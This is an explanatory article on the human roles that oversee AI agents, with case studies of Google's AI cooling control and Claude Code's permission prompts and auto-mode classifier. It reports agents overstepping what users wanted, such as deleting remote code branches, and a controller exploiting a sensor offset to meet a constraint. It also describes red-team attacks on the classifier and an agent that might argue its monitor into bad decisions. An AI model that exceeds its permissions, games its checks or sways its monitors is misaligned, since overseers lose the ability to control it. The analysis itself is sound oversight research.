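# Human approvers, knowledge contributors and correctors in the operation of AI agents

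## The three human roles and the loop said to connect them

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, in software or in the physical world. Unlike a chatbot, which only produces an answer, an agent may query a database, edit a file, send a message and check the result before it picks its next step. Some agents steer cars or move robot arms. Because such actions can do damage, companies that run agents usually involve people in three roles: approving or refusing risky actions, supplying knowledge that the agent lacks, and correcting it when it errs.

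People often claim that these roles form a cycle. An agent that works reliably earns trust, trust leads to more use, use produces data, and the data make the agent more reliable. If so, the benefits of human supervision make up for the effort it takes, and supervision becomes less necessary over time. But one part of this claim can be false while the others are true.

### One agent and the people around it

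*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of research on agents, lists four parts: the language model, which is often all people mean by "agent"; the harness, the software around the model that manages its instructions, memory, tools and permissions; the environment in which the agent acts; and the delegator, the user or institution that gives it a goal and the authority to pursue it. Changing the harness alone can change the results. Much of what people contribute to an agent goes into the harness.

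In an invented example, an online shop puts an agent in charge of its servers. The agent watches the load, restarts programs that hang, adds machines before busy hours and clears full disks. The shop's management is the delegator, and an engineer is on call.

One night the disk that holds the order database is nearly full, and the agent proposes to delete forty old backups. The harness holds the command until the engineer consents. She is an approver, a person who must consent before the agent carries out a given action. She has decision authority over deletions, meaning the power, in law or in the system's design, to settle whether an action goes ahead. The agent has that authority over restarts because management set the harness to let them through without approval.

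She refuses because four of the forty backups are quarter-end copies that the shop must keep for its auditors, a requirement missing from the agent's files. The next morning an accountant adds the rule to the instructions that the agent reads before each job. He is a knowledge contributor, a person who supplies facts, rules or procedures that the agent acts on. He has no authority over individual deletions, but his rule affects all later ones.

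A week later the agent restarts all the payment servers at once in the middle of the afternoon. The engineer halts it and brings the servers back one at a time. She is now a corrector, a person who stops, overrides or repairs the agent's behaviour, whether or not the agent later learns from it. In this case the shop can take payments again, but the agent has learned nothing and may repeat the mistake until somebody writes a rule, narrows its permissions or retrains the model.

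The customers whose payments failed hold none of these roles. Zhu and Cai place affected people outside the system because they neither delegated the work nor operated the agent, and argue that these people need their own channels for notice, complaint and remedy.

### Before, during or after the action

The engineer can exercise her authority at three moments. With approval before each action, the agent does nothing until she says yes. With monitoring, the agent proceeds while she watches, and she can intervene by taking over or redirecting it. With review afterwards, she reads the log in the morning and reverses what she can, which is enough for a needless restart but too late for a deleted backup.

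Another arrangement, escalation, leaves the timing to the agent, which hands a case to a human when it is uncertain or when a rule requires it. This saves human attention, but it works only if the agent or the rule selects the right cases.

Approval before each action has weaknesses, although it looks like the safest of these. Zhu and Cai list requests that come too often, are too technical for the person who receives them, or arrive after the decision that mattered. Frequent requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after approving many similar requests. There are measurements of this from the coding agent Claude Code.

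The usual names for these arrangements owe much to the debate over weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, defined a human-in-the-loop weapon as one that selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon acts under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and a human-out-of-the-loop weapon acts without any human input. The report also counted a human-on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that the weapon is in effect out of the loop. Similarly, if the server agent's commands scroll past faster than the engineer can read them, her stop button gives her very little control.

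Human approvers can also authorize a kind of system and its conditions of use instead of each action. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a human to command every shot. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Any monitoring of individual engagements falls to someone else. The directive exempts some operator-supervised systems from senior review, including those that defend manned bases against sudden attack.

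Humans may be moving from commanding AI to monitoring it. According to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 describes an expected shift from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them while humans monitor. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

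### What monitoring demands of a person

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to weapons, aviation and machine learning. In weapons, the person authorises consequential actions; in aviation, they must prevent unintended harm; and in machine learning, their feedback trains the system further. The user of an agent today may have all three jobs at once.

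The classic argument about why the operator's job is hard comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses chemical plants, power stations and flight decks. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. An expert who has spent a long time only watching may have become a novice again. The operator also takes over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. If an alarm calls her in, she lacks a current picture of the process because she has had no time beforehand to build one. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control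 room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

Monitoring is no easier, because experiments on vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. The most serious difficulty is that a company installs the computer because it decides faster than the operator and weighs more variables, and then asks the operator to confirm that it decides well. Bainbridge wrote, "The human monitor has been given an impossible task." She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

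She recommended that operators take hands-on control for a period in each shift and practice on simulators. She also recommended automatic shutdown where that is simple and cheap. Where a human must follow the details, she wanted computers to decide by methods and at a speed the human can follow, even if other methods are more efficient.

Part of this argument may apply less to AI agents because it depends on time pressure. An aircraft in the air cannot wait while the crew thinks, but the shop's backups can wait until the engineer has read the list. Zhu and Cai also note that people can inspect a coding agent's changes in a line-by-line comparison, check part of them with tests, and often undo them. Fading skill and wandering attention do not depend on time pressure, however, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that both already affect people who oversee agents. Their position paper draws on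 developers' accounts of tedious supervision and on studies of people who use generative AI, and it calls for research on the effect across real deployments.

Bainbridge's "impossible task" also depends on the monitor knowing nothing relevant that the machine doesn't. The engineer could not have chosen forty backups faster than the agent, but she knew about the auditors. Bainbridge's description fits an approver who sees only what the agent sees, but an approver with outside knowledge can be right to refuse even when the agent is better at the task.

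### What European law asks of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" systems. These include stand-alone systems for uses such as hiring, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and machinery. The text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, puts the duty first on the provider, the company that places the system on the market. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it are able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

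- understand its capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

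Article 14 treats these as abilities and does not in general require a person to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organisation using the system (the deployer) acts on it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where Union or national law considers it disproportionate.

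The list serves correctors well and approvers adequately, but it has no item for knowledge contributors. An overseer may therefore have the right to reverse an output but no way to tell the system why it was wrong. The second item also requires only awareness of automation bias, and an operator who is aware of it still tires after half an hour. Mitchell and colleagues object that governance frameworks contain little about whether overseers can realistically do what the rules expect at each decision.

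These duties do not yet apply. They were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* specifies that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, so it applies to Article 14, which is in Section 2.

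### Where human knowledge goes

A knowledge contributor adds to the agent's record of its surroundings. Engineers often call this record a world model. Zhu and Cai warn that researchers use the term for materially different things, including learned predictors and explicit simulations. Language-model agents also rely on written context, which serves a similar purpose. How a contributor adds a fact depends on which of these the agent has.

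A learned predictor is a network trained on data to forecast what comes next. V-JEPA 2, for example, could plan the movements of robot arms after its developers trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on fewer than 62 hours of robot video. Suppose the shop's agent has a small predictor that forecasts traffic. The engineer knows that Friday is a sale day, but she cannot write that into the network. She has to collect records of earlier sale days, retrain the network on them, and test whether the forecast improved.

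An explicit map or database is simpler to amend. If the agent consults a table of machines and their dependencies, the engineer corrects a row and the agent uses the new value at its next lookup. Anyone can inspect the row. But the table may not have been designed with a column for a fact like "the auditors need this one".

Written context is text that the agent reads as it works, such as instructions, notes and retrieved documents. The accountant's rule about quarter-end backups is an example. It took him a minute to write, and text can hold almost any fact. But the model has to read the rule, connect it with the backups in question and comply. The accountant can check that the rule is in the file, but to find out whether the agent will follow it, he has to observe later deletions.

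When a company reports that its agent "learns from its users", it may mean that it retrained a model, or that someone edited a table or wrote a note. A retrained model may apply what it learned for every customer, while a note in one shop's files helps only that shop.

### The four links of the loop

The trust-usage-data loop is the claimed cycle in which reliability raises trust, trust raises use, use yields data, and data raises reliability. Each link is a separate causal claim and needs its own test.

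Reliability here means how often the agent does the task correctly and without unintended harm, measured on the same kind of task over time. The success rate on a single run can make an agent look more reliable than it is. Zhu and Cai set out that if an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each run and its errors are independent, it succeeds *k* times in a row with probability *p* to the power *k*. At 95% per run, ten clean runs in a row happen only about 60% of the time. Access to more tools may make an agent more useful, but we can't infer from this how reliable it is on the old tasks.

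Testing whether reliability raises trust requires measuring the two separately, because trust can rise for other reasons. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy. A rising approval rate is also ambiguous, since the agent may have improved or the approver may be more tired.

Using an agent also doesn't prove that people trust it. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. The plant's records would have shown steady use of the automation whenever a manager was there. To test the link fairly, researchers need to study people who are free to decline the agent and check whether those who trust it more also use it more.

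The link from use to data seems the safest of the four, since more tasks should produce more records. But the most instructive records are often corrections, and these reach the developer only if somebody notices an error and reports it:

corrections received = tasks × error rate × share of errors noticed × share of those reported

The figures below are invented. They cover the server agent from its first months to a later period, when it has become more reliable and its overseers have relaxed.

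| | First months | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Error rate | 5% | 1% |
| Errors made | 500 | 300 |
| Share of errors noticed | 50% | 10% |
| Errors noticed | 250 | 30 |
| Share of those reported | 20% | 20% |
| Corrections received | 50 | 6 |
| Errors nobody noticed | 250 | 270 |

Use has tripled and corrections have fallen from 50 to 6. The agent makes fewer mistakes than before, so corrections would have fallen to 30 even if people had kept noticing half the errors. The rest of the fall, from 30 to 6, comes from people paying less attention, as Bainbridge would predict for a system that has run acceptably for a long time. At the later rates, the shop would need 250,000 tasks to collect 50 corrections.

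The bottom row of the table matters more to the shop. Each task is safer than before, but the number of errors that nobody noticed has risen slightly. A manager who counted only reported corrections would see them drop from 50 to 2 per 10,000 tasks and might conclude that the agent had become twenty-five times better, when it had become five times better.

The shop can repair this link with extra work. If an engineer checked 1,000 of the later tasks at random and missed nothing, she would expect to find about ten errors, more than the six that reached the developer from all 30,000. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to measure directly what share the overseer catches. A thermometer or software test also records a bad result whether or not anyone is watching. Where such signals cover the errors that matter, the loop depends far less on human vigilance.

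The last link, from data to reliability, holds only if someone uses the data and the data favour better work. Mitchell and colleagues describe how the loop could instead weaken oversight. A tired overseer approves plans because they read smoothly. If the developer treats those approvals as evidence of success, training favours confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next overseer less careful. They present this as a potential loop and do not measure it in agents, although user feedback did contribute to the failure of OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025. Running the same tasks before and after an update that changed only the data would test whether the data improved reliability. Developers seldom make this test easy, because they often release a new base model at the same time, and it may account for the whole gain.

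Three questions therefore apply to each of the nine cases, from Google's data-centre cooling to the GPT-4o update. Who decided, by law or by the system's design, whether an action went ahead? What did the human add that the agent lacked: consent, a fact, a repair, or only a signature? What was measured, on which tasks, and did the company selling the agent do the measuring?

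## Data-centre cooling at Google: from recommendations to supervised control

Servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and a data centre needs pumps, chillers (large refrigeration machines) and cooling towers to carry it away. Operators control this equipment by choosing setpoints, which are target values such as a water temperature or a flow rate, and ordinary controllers keep each machine at its setpoint. Choosing a good combination of setpoints is difficult because it involves trade-offs that change with the weather and the load. For example, colder water from the cooling towers takes more fan power but lets the chillers work less.

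Between 2016 and 2018, Google moved the choice of setpoints at several data centres from its operators to an AI system. At first, the operators approved the system's recommendations and carried them out. Later, they became knowledge contributors, who supplied the limits within which the system acted, and correctors, who could switch it off at any time.

### 2016: operators carry out the advice

The first version used data that thousands of sensors had already collected. Its world model was a learned predictor made of several groups of neural networks (Evans and Gao, 2016, *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*). One group predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy a building uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.12, the building uses 12 units of energy on overhead for every 100 its computing equipment uses. Two more groups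 predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommended setting would not push the plant past its operating limits.

According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), data-centre managers had full authority to decide whether to carry out the recommendations, and their staff implemented the ones they accepted.

Evans and Gao reported 40% less energy for cooling and a 15% smaller PUE overhead, which also includes electrical losses. In the example above, the PUE would fall from 1.12 to about 1.10. Their evidence comes from a test at one live data centre. On the typical day they show, PUE dropped when the engineers turned the recommendations on and jumped back up when they turned them off. This is good evidence that the system caused the drop, but one day of data can't show how large the saving would be in other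 seasons or at other sites.

The operators told DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that the system had also taught them to spread the cooling load across more machines. But they found that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether automation could save as much energy. Their request fits the claim that people trust reliable systems more and so use them more, but nobody measured trust, and the operators gave the work involved as their reason.

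### 2018: the five-minute control cycle

In the next version, the system applied its own settings. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a cycle that repeats every five minutes:

1. The AI system, which runs in the cloud, takes a snapshot of the cooling plant from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature.
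3. The system discards combinations that would break a safety constraint or in which it has low confidence, and selects the one that should use the least energy.
4. The local control system at the data centre checks the selected settings against its own constraints and then applies them.

Operators can leave AI control at any point in the cycle, and a human command overrides the AI. The system also leaves AI control automatically if it violates a safety constraint.

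A five-minute cycle means 288 decisions a day. Requiring operators to approve each one would likely have caused approval fatigue, and most would have concerned small adjustments. Google instead let the system decide individual settings, while operators kept authority over the limits and over whether the system ran at all. Google chose when to transfer this authority, whereas a regulator set the stages for prescription renewals in Utah.

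The arrangement avoids part of the problem Bainbridge described. An operator who exits AI control doesn't have to run the plant by hand with skills that may have faded, because the conventional rules and heuristics on site take over. Someone still has to maintain those rules and notice problems that the automatic checks miss.

Gamble and Gao reported that the system improved cooling efficiency by 12% at launch and by around 30% nine months later. They measured energy input per ton of cooling against the plant's history before AI control, so their figures are not comparable with the 40% figure from 2016, which was measured by switching recommendations on and off. Google had also confined the new system to a narrower operating range, giving up some energy savings for safety.

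Energy savings alone do not show that the system was reliable. Gamble and Gao call the system safe and dependable, but they give no count of constraint violations, automatic shutdowns or operator interventions. Electronics Cooling's *DCIM and DeepMind Take 2 AI to Control Google's Data Center Cooling* (2018) noted that much of Google's data still appeared to be unpublished.

### Trials in two commercial buildings

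DeepMind and Google later tested a similar system outside their own data centres and published far more detail. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports work with Trane, a supplier of building management systems, at two sites. One was a university plant that cooled several campus buildings, and the other was a building with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

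At each site, the AI system and Trane's rule-based controller alternated daily for three months. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each handover so that one controller's settings would not affect the other's results. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The AI system used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less in the mixed-use building. Because engineers had tuned Trane's rules before the trial, Luo and colleagues expect larger savings over an average plant.

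This comparison is stronger than the one with Google's historical baseline because both controllers operated in much the same weather and with much the same equipment. But it covers only two sites, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence as two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

Luo and colleagues also used the trials to measure something closer to reliability, namely how often each system stayed within limits on sensor readings, such as a maximum water temperature. The AI system did so about as often as Trane's rules, so its advantage over them was in energy use.

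Control was divided much as it had been at Google. The plant ran on Trane's rules by default, and the AI system took over only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the rules if the system broke a limit by too much or found no permissible action. DeepMind and Trane could also disable the system if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations, and then only Trane could turn it back on.

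### Turning operators' knowledge into constraints

Google's operators contributed knowledge by defining the safety constraints, but Gamble and Gao say little about how the operators compiled the list. Luo and colleagues show that this can take a lot of work. Facility managers can easily tell when something is wrong in a given situation, but listing every such situation in advance, in mathematical form, is much harder, and they had never needed to do it before.

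After many discussions, the list contained 59 constraints on actions and 24 on sensor readings. The system can always meet a constraint on actions. For example, if a chiller's setpoint must not exceed 42°F, the system never proposes a higher one. Constraints on sensor readings require a forecast, because the water temperature in 15 minutes also depends on the weather and the load.

For these forecasts the researchers trained ten neural networks on the same data from different starting points, and used the disagreement between them as a measure of uncertainty. The system kept an action only if

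average prediction + spread of the ten predictions ≤ limit

The system stays further from a limit when its predictions are less certain. Suppose the limit is 45°F and the average prediction is 44.2°F. If the spread is 0.5°F, the sum is 44.7°F and the action passes. If the spread is 1°F, the sum is 45.2°F and the system discards the action.

The constraints in the first list sometimes conflicted, leaving the system with no permissible action. The engineers also compared the AI's decisions with those made under Trane's rules and found that some constraints prevented the AI from taking useful actions that were being taken under Trane's rules. They worked with Trane to relax those constraints. These corrections changed the agent's later behaviour because people edited an explicit list, not because a model learned from being overruled.

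Expert knowledge entered in several other places:

- The researchers selected 50 of 176 available measurements as inputs, partly on the basis of what experts knew about the plant.
- They wrote rules for the number of chillers to run and did not leave this to the neural networks. A chiller must not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so the decision requires looking further ahead than the others.
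- They tested each new model against a few dozen known relationships. At a load of about 200 tons, for example, two chillers use more energy than one, while at 800 tons they use less. The combined score on these tests became the main criterion for putting a new model into service.
- Together with Trane and the facility managers, they found sensors that were stuck, gave impossible readings or used different units from the constraints.

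The choice of sensor for a constraint matters because the system optimises against that sensor's readings. At one point the sensors inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the main supply sensor, which had a limit of 45°F. The system learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which gave exactly 45°F at the main sensor. Luo and colleagues count this as a useful discovery, and it saved energy without breaking the constraint. But if the main sensor had been reading too low, the water would have been warmer than the managers wanted, and the readings would still have met the constraint.

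### What could explain the rising savings

Gamble and Gao attribute the rise in savings from 12% to 30% to data: "these systems get better over time with more data". Their graph shows the number of training examples growing from roughly 12 million in September 2017 to more than 80 million in July 2018, while the savings also grow. But the number of examples rises in an almost straight line over time, so anything else that changed steadily over those months would match the savings just as well.

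Weather is an obvious possible explanation for the improvement. Dan Fuenffinger, a Google data-centre operator, was amazed that the AI had learned to use winter conditions to produce colder water, and added, "Rules don't get better over time, but AI does." His example may well show learning, but it also shows that winter offered savings that summer did not. Luo and colleagues found the same pattern in their trials, where the AI system's advantage was largest in cool weather and at low loads. A plant running near full capacity on a hot day has few choices left to optimise.

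Google's graph also plots a trailing twelve-month figure, which can rise without any learning. For example, a controller that never improves might save 12% in September and 32% in each of the next eight months because the weather is cooler. An average that starts in September and counts each month equally would then rise from 12% to about 30% by the end of May. These monthly figures are invented, but Gamble and Gao give no breakdown by season that would rule out a similar effect. They also don't say whether they adjusted the historical baseline for weather.

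In the commercial buildings the savings also grew during the trial, but Luo and colleagues are more cautious about the cause. They suggest that the model may have learned from more data, software fixes may have helped, or autumn may have left more room for optimisation. The relaxed constraints may also have contributed. Alternating days between AI and rule-based control makes the comparison fair, but it can't separate these causes, because the size of the AI's advantage depends on the weather.

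A direct test would alternate a frozen early copy of the model with the updated one, under the same constraints and in the same season. Luo and colleagues explain that such a comparison would have taken too long for their trials. How much of the later improvement came from data is therefore unknown, both in their trials and at Google. Gamble and Gao also expected to widen the system's operating limits as the technology matured, which could raise savings even if the model learned nothing more. Trust would then improve results by giving the agent more freedom, without relying on the last two links of the loop.

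The commercial system started with less than a year of records from Trane's rules. A model trained on these records often failed to account for the effect of its own actions, because the rules had kept many settings constant and the records had no evidence of what would happen if someone changed them. The researchers eventually trained only on data from days when the AI was in control, although they had about ten times as much data from the rules.

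An experiment on a Google server floor shows how much the kind of data matters. Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, built three versions of a controller for fans and water valves and ran each for about a day:

| Training data | Average cost of control (no unit given) |
|---|---|
| 3 hours of deliberate random variation within safe limits | 110.2 |
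| 1 week of records from the existing controllers | 117.9 |
| 3 hours of an AI controller choosing what it thought best | 140.4 |

The costs cover only periods when temperature and pressure were close to target. Weather and server load differed somewhat between the three days, but the controllers ranked the same when the researchers compared similar conditions. Training on three hours of deliberately varied operation produced a better controller than training on a week of ordinary operation, which provided 56 times as much data. The worst controller was trained on data from an AI that always chose the action it already considered best.

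This weakens the link between use and better performance. An agent in normal operation may produce many records but learn little from them, because it keeps repeating what it knows. To address this, Luo and colleagues made their system try promising but uncertain actions in 5% of its decisions. Someone has to approve such experiments, and the operators' constraints limit how far they can go.

### Later systems

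Other groups have tried to avoid experiments on live equipment. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) explains that the company trained its controller in a simulator because learning on the live plant could cause unsafe temperatures.

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a cooling controller using only historical records from a commercial data centre. Because these records varied little, they built knowledge of the server room into the neural network, including which sensors were close to which cooling units. They also used on-site engineers' experience to set a limit on the temperature of the air leaving those units. In 2,000 hours of experiments at the data centre, the system saved 14–21% of cooling energy without violating any safety or operational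 constraint. The evaluation was not fully independent, because some of the researchers worked for Global Data Solutions, a company that took part in the project. Still, the results suggest that a controller can perform well without first collecting data from its own use.

In 2026 most of the news came from companies. Phaidra (2026), which sells AI agents for data centres, announced results from live clusters of liquid-cooled AI chips. Conventional controllers react only after the coolant has warmed up, three to five minutes late. Phaidra's agent uses the chips' power draw to adjust the cooling within ten seconds. The company claims that temperatures overshot their targets by 75–80% less than with well-tuned conventional control. Phaidra argues that this added stability would let operators run warmer water and save energy. WAM's *Ministry of Energy & Infrastructure, Khazna, Agility announce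 pilot to implement Phaidra* (2026) announced a pilot in the United Arab Emirates to assess Phaidra's agents in data centres and district cooling, but there were no results yet.

*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a research survey, concludes that evidence from real deployments has not kept up with the sophistication of the algorithms. Not all operators have followed Google in handing over control. In *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations*, Salivio (2026) reported in October that Aligned Data Centers was introducing another Phaidra product, Prism, across its sites. Prism reads sensor data and operating documents, looks for early signs of faults and advises staff, but its access is read-only, so it cannot change setpoints.

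## Permission prompts in Claude Code: what frequent approval catches

Coding agents write and run software on a developer's computer. Unlike Google's operators, who weren't asked to approve 288 cooling decisions a day, many users of these agents have had to approve dozens or even hundreds of actions a day. Until August 2026, Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, asked for permission by default before most actions. Anthropic has since given most of these decisions to an automated check. To justify the change, it published measurements of how often human approvers stop a dangerous command.

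### From permission prompts to auto mode

In Claude Code's Manual mode, as it is now called, the agent stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's documentation. If a developer asks it to fix a failing test, it reads the relevant files without asking. It then shows a permission prompt with the exact change or command before each later step: editing the code, running the test, installing a missing package and running the test again. The developer has decision authority over each of these steps, but she has to exercise it many times an hour.

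Many users bypassed prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of active command-line users had written a rule by June 2026 that allowed some commands in advance. At some point, 62% had either turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Without an automated check, these users would often have had no check at all.

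Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the automated check on 24 March as a research preview for customers on its Team plan. Auto mode became available to all Claude Code users on 10 July. From 14 August, new sessions on individual and team subscriptions started in auto mode unless the user had already chosen another default. Newer versions of Claude Code extend this to every plan. Sessions still start in Manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week.

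### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, Claude Code handles each action in a fixed order, with a few exceptions:

1. It applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, refuse it or require a permission prompt.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, where the developer can usually undo a bad edit.
3. It sends everything else to a classifier, a second language model that allows or blocks the action.
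4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, or asks the user.

Auto mode escalates to the user by rule, pausing after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The user then gets permission prompts again, and auto mode resumes once she approves the prompted action.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account from March, describes a two-stage classifier. A fast filter answers yes or no and errs towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews it again, reasoning step by step before deciding. On 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' work, the fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

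The second stage also let more harmful actions through. Anthropic had collected 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. The fast filter missed 6.6% of them and the full classifier missed 17%. The 17% figure is a rough estimate because there were so few cases, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent could not argue the classifier into a bad decision. A human approver who reads the agent's account of its work lacks this protection against the smooth summaries that worried Mitchell and colleagues.

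A user who reads a permission prompt knows what she has consented to, but auto mode's classifier has to infer it. In one case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of the code. The agent prepared to delete branches on the remote server, although the user may have wanted to remove only the copies on their own machine. Auto mode would block this deletion because the request was vague and the action irreversible. But in most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous and then treated a vague remark as consent.

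Users can supply some of this knowledge in advance. If a developer writes "don't push" (don't upload changes), the classifier blocks uploads that it would otherwise allow. That instruction can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation, so the documentation recommends an explicit deny rule for anyone who needs a firm guarantee.

Anthropic also improved the classifier by looking for its failures. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing it with synthetic attacks and shared a set that had succeeded. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the environment it was protecting. When Apollo retested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

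This is fairly good evidence that data improves reliability, the last link of the trust-usage-data loop, because the second test included new cases. But the data came from specialists searching for errors, not from ordinary use or user approvals.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic compared how its classifier and 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, judged the same clearly dangerous commands. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment that existed only for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

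The testers stopped 143 of the commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. The classifier stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that 800 commands were stopped only by the classifier and 6 only by a tester, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

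Requiring approval from both the classifier and a human for every command would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Adding the human approver raises the classifier's catch rate by about 0.6 percentage points in this design.

A second reviewer is most useful when they catch what the first one misses. The testers stopped about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, but they stopped 6. Perhaps the commands that the classifier allowed looked less dangerous to people too.

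The testers also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain the testers' decline, but Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor randomized when the dangerous command appeared. The testers who had answered 50 or more prompts may therefore have been the ones who clicked through fastest from the start.

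Fatigue within a session explains only a small part of the gap. Early in their sessions, when they should have been most alert, five out of six testers approved the dangerous command. If all of them had kept to that early rate, they would have stopped about 180 commands, far fewer than the classifier's 937, so rest breaks alone would not make this kind of review effective.

One reason to be careful with these results is that Anthropic sells Claude Code, commissioned the study and published it to support a change to the product. Another is that the testers had no stake in the code, and nothing of theirs could break. Doctors who review an AI system's prescription renewals, or a developer whose own company's database is at risk, might read the prompts more closely.

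The study also used only clearly dangerous commands, so it did not measure how often each reviewer would stop a harmless one. A reviewer who blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false-block rate from March suggests that the classifier is far from doing that, although Anthropic has changed it since. Human approvers also had no chance to use private knowledge, because the danger was clear from the commands themselves. The quarter-end backups in the opening example looked like any other old files, and a study of cases like that might find that human approvers add much more than 0.6 points.

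Willison (2026), an outside observer, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that constant prompts are a poor safeguard. However, he wants more independent confirmation of the classifier's security and prefers to limit what an agent can reach.

### Approved commands and rejected plans

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Anthropic reported a rate of 93% in March and interprets the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

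The approval rate alone can't show how many dangerous prompts a reviewer catches. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who stops only that one approves 99.9% of prompts, almost the same rate as a reviewer who approves everything and catches nothing. Telling them apart requires knowing which prompts were dangerous, as the vendor did in the tester study.

By comparison, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents when it researches a task before editing anything. So the same population of users does push back when the question is different. Users see a plan once, before the work begins, and it covers what they want and how to get there, whereas a permission prompt may be their fortieth that morning and concern the wording of a command.

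Many of the 39% may be requests for a different approach rather than cases of prevented harm, though, because the user can keep Claude Code in planning and tell it what to change. In those cases the user contributes knowledge as well as withholding consent. Such a correction is probably worth more to the agent than a click on "approve", which carries little information if the user hasn't read the command. Such clicks would also make poor training data, a problem related to the one with the user feedback behind the GPT-4o update.

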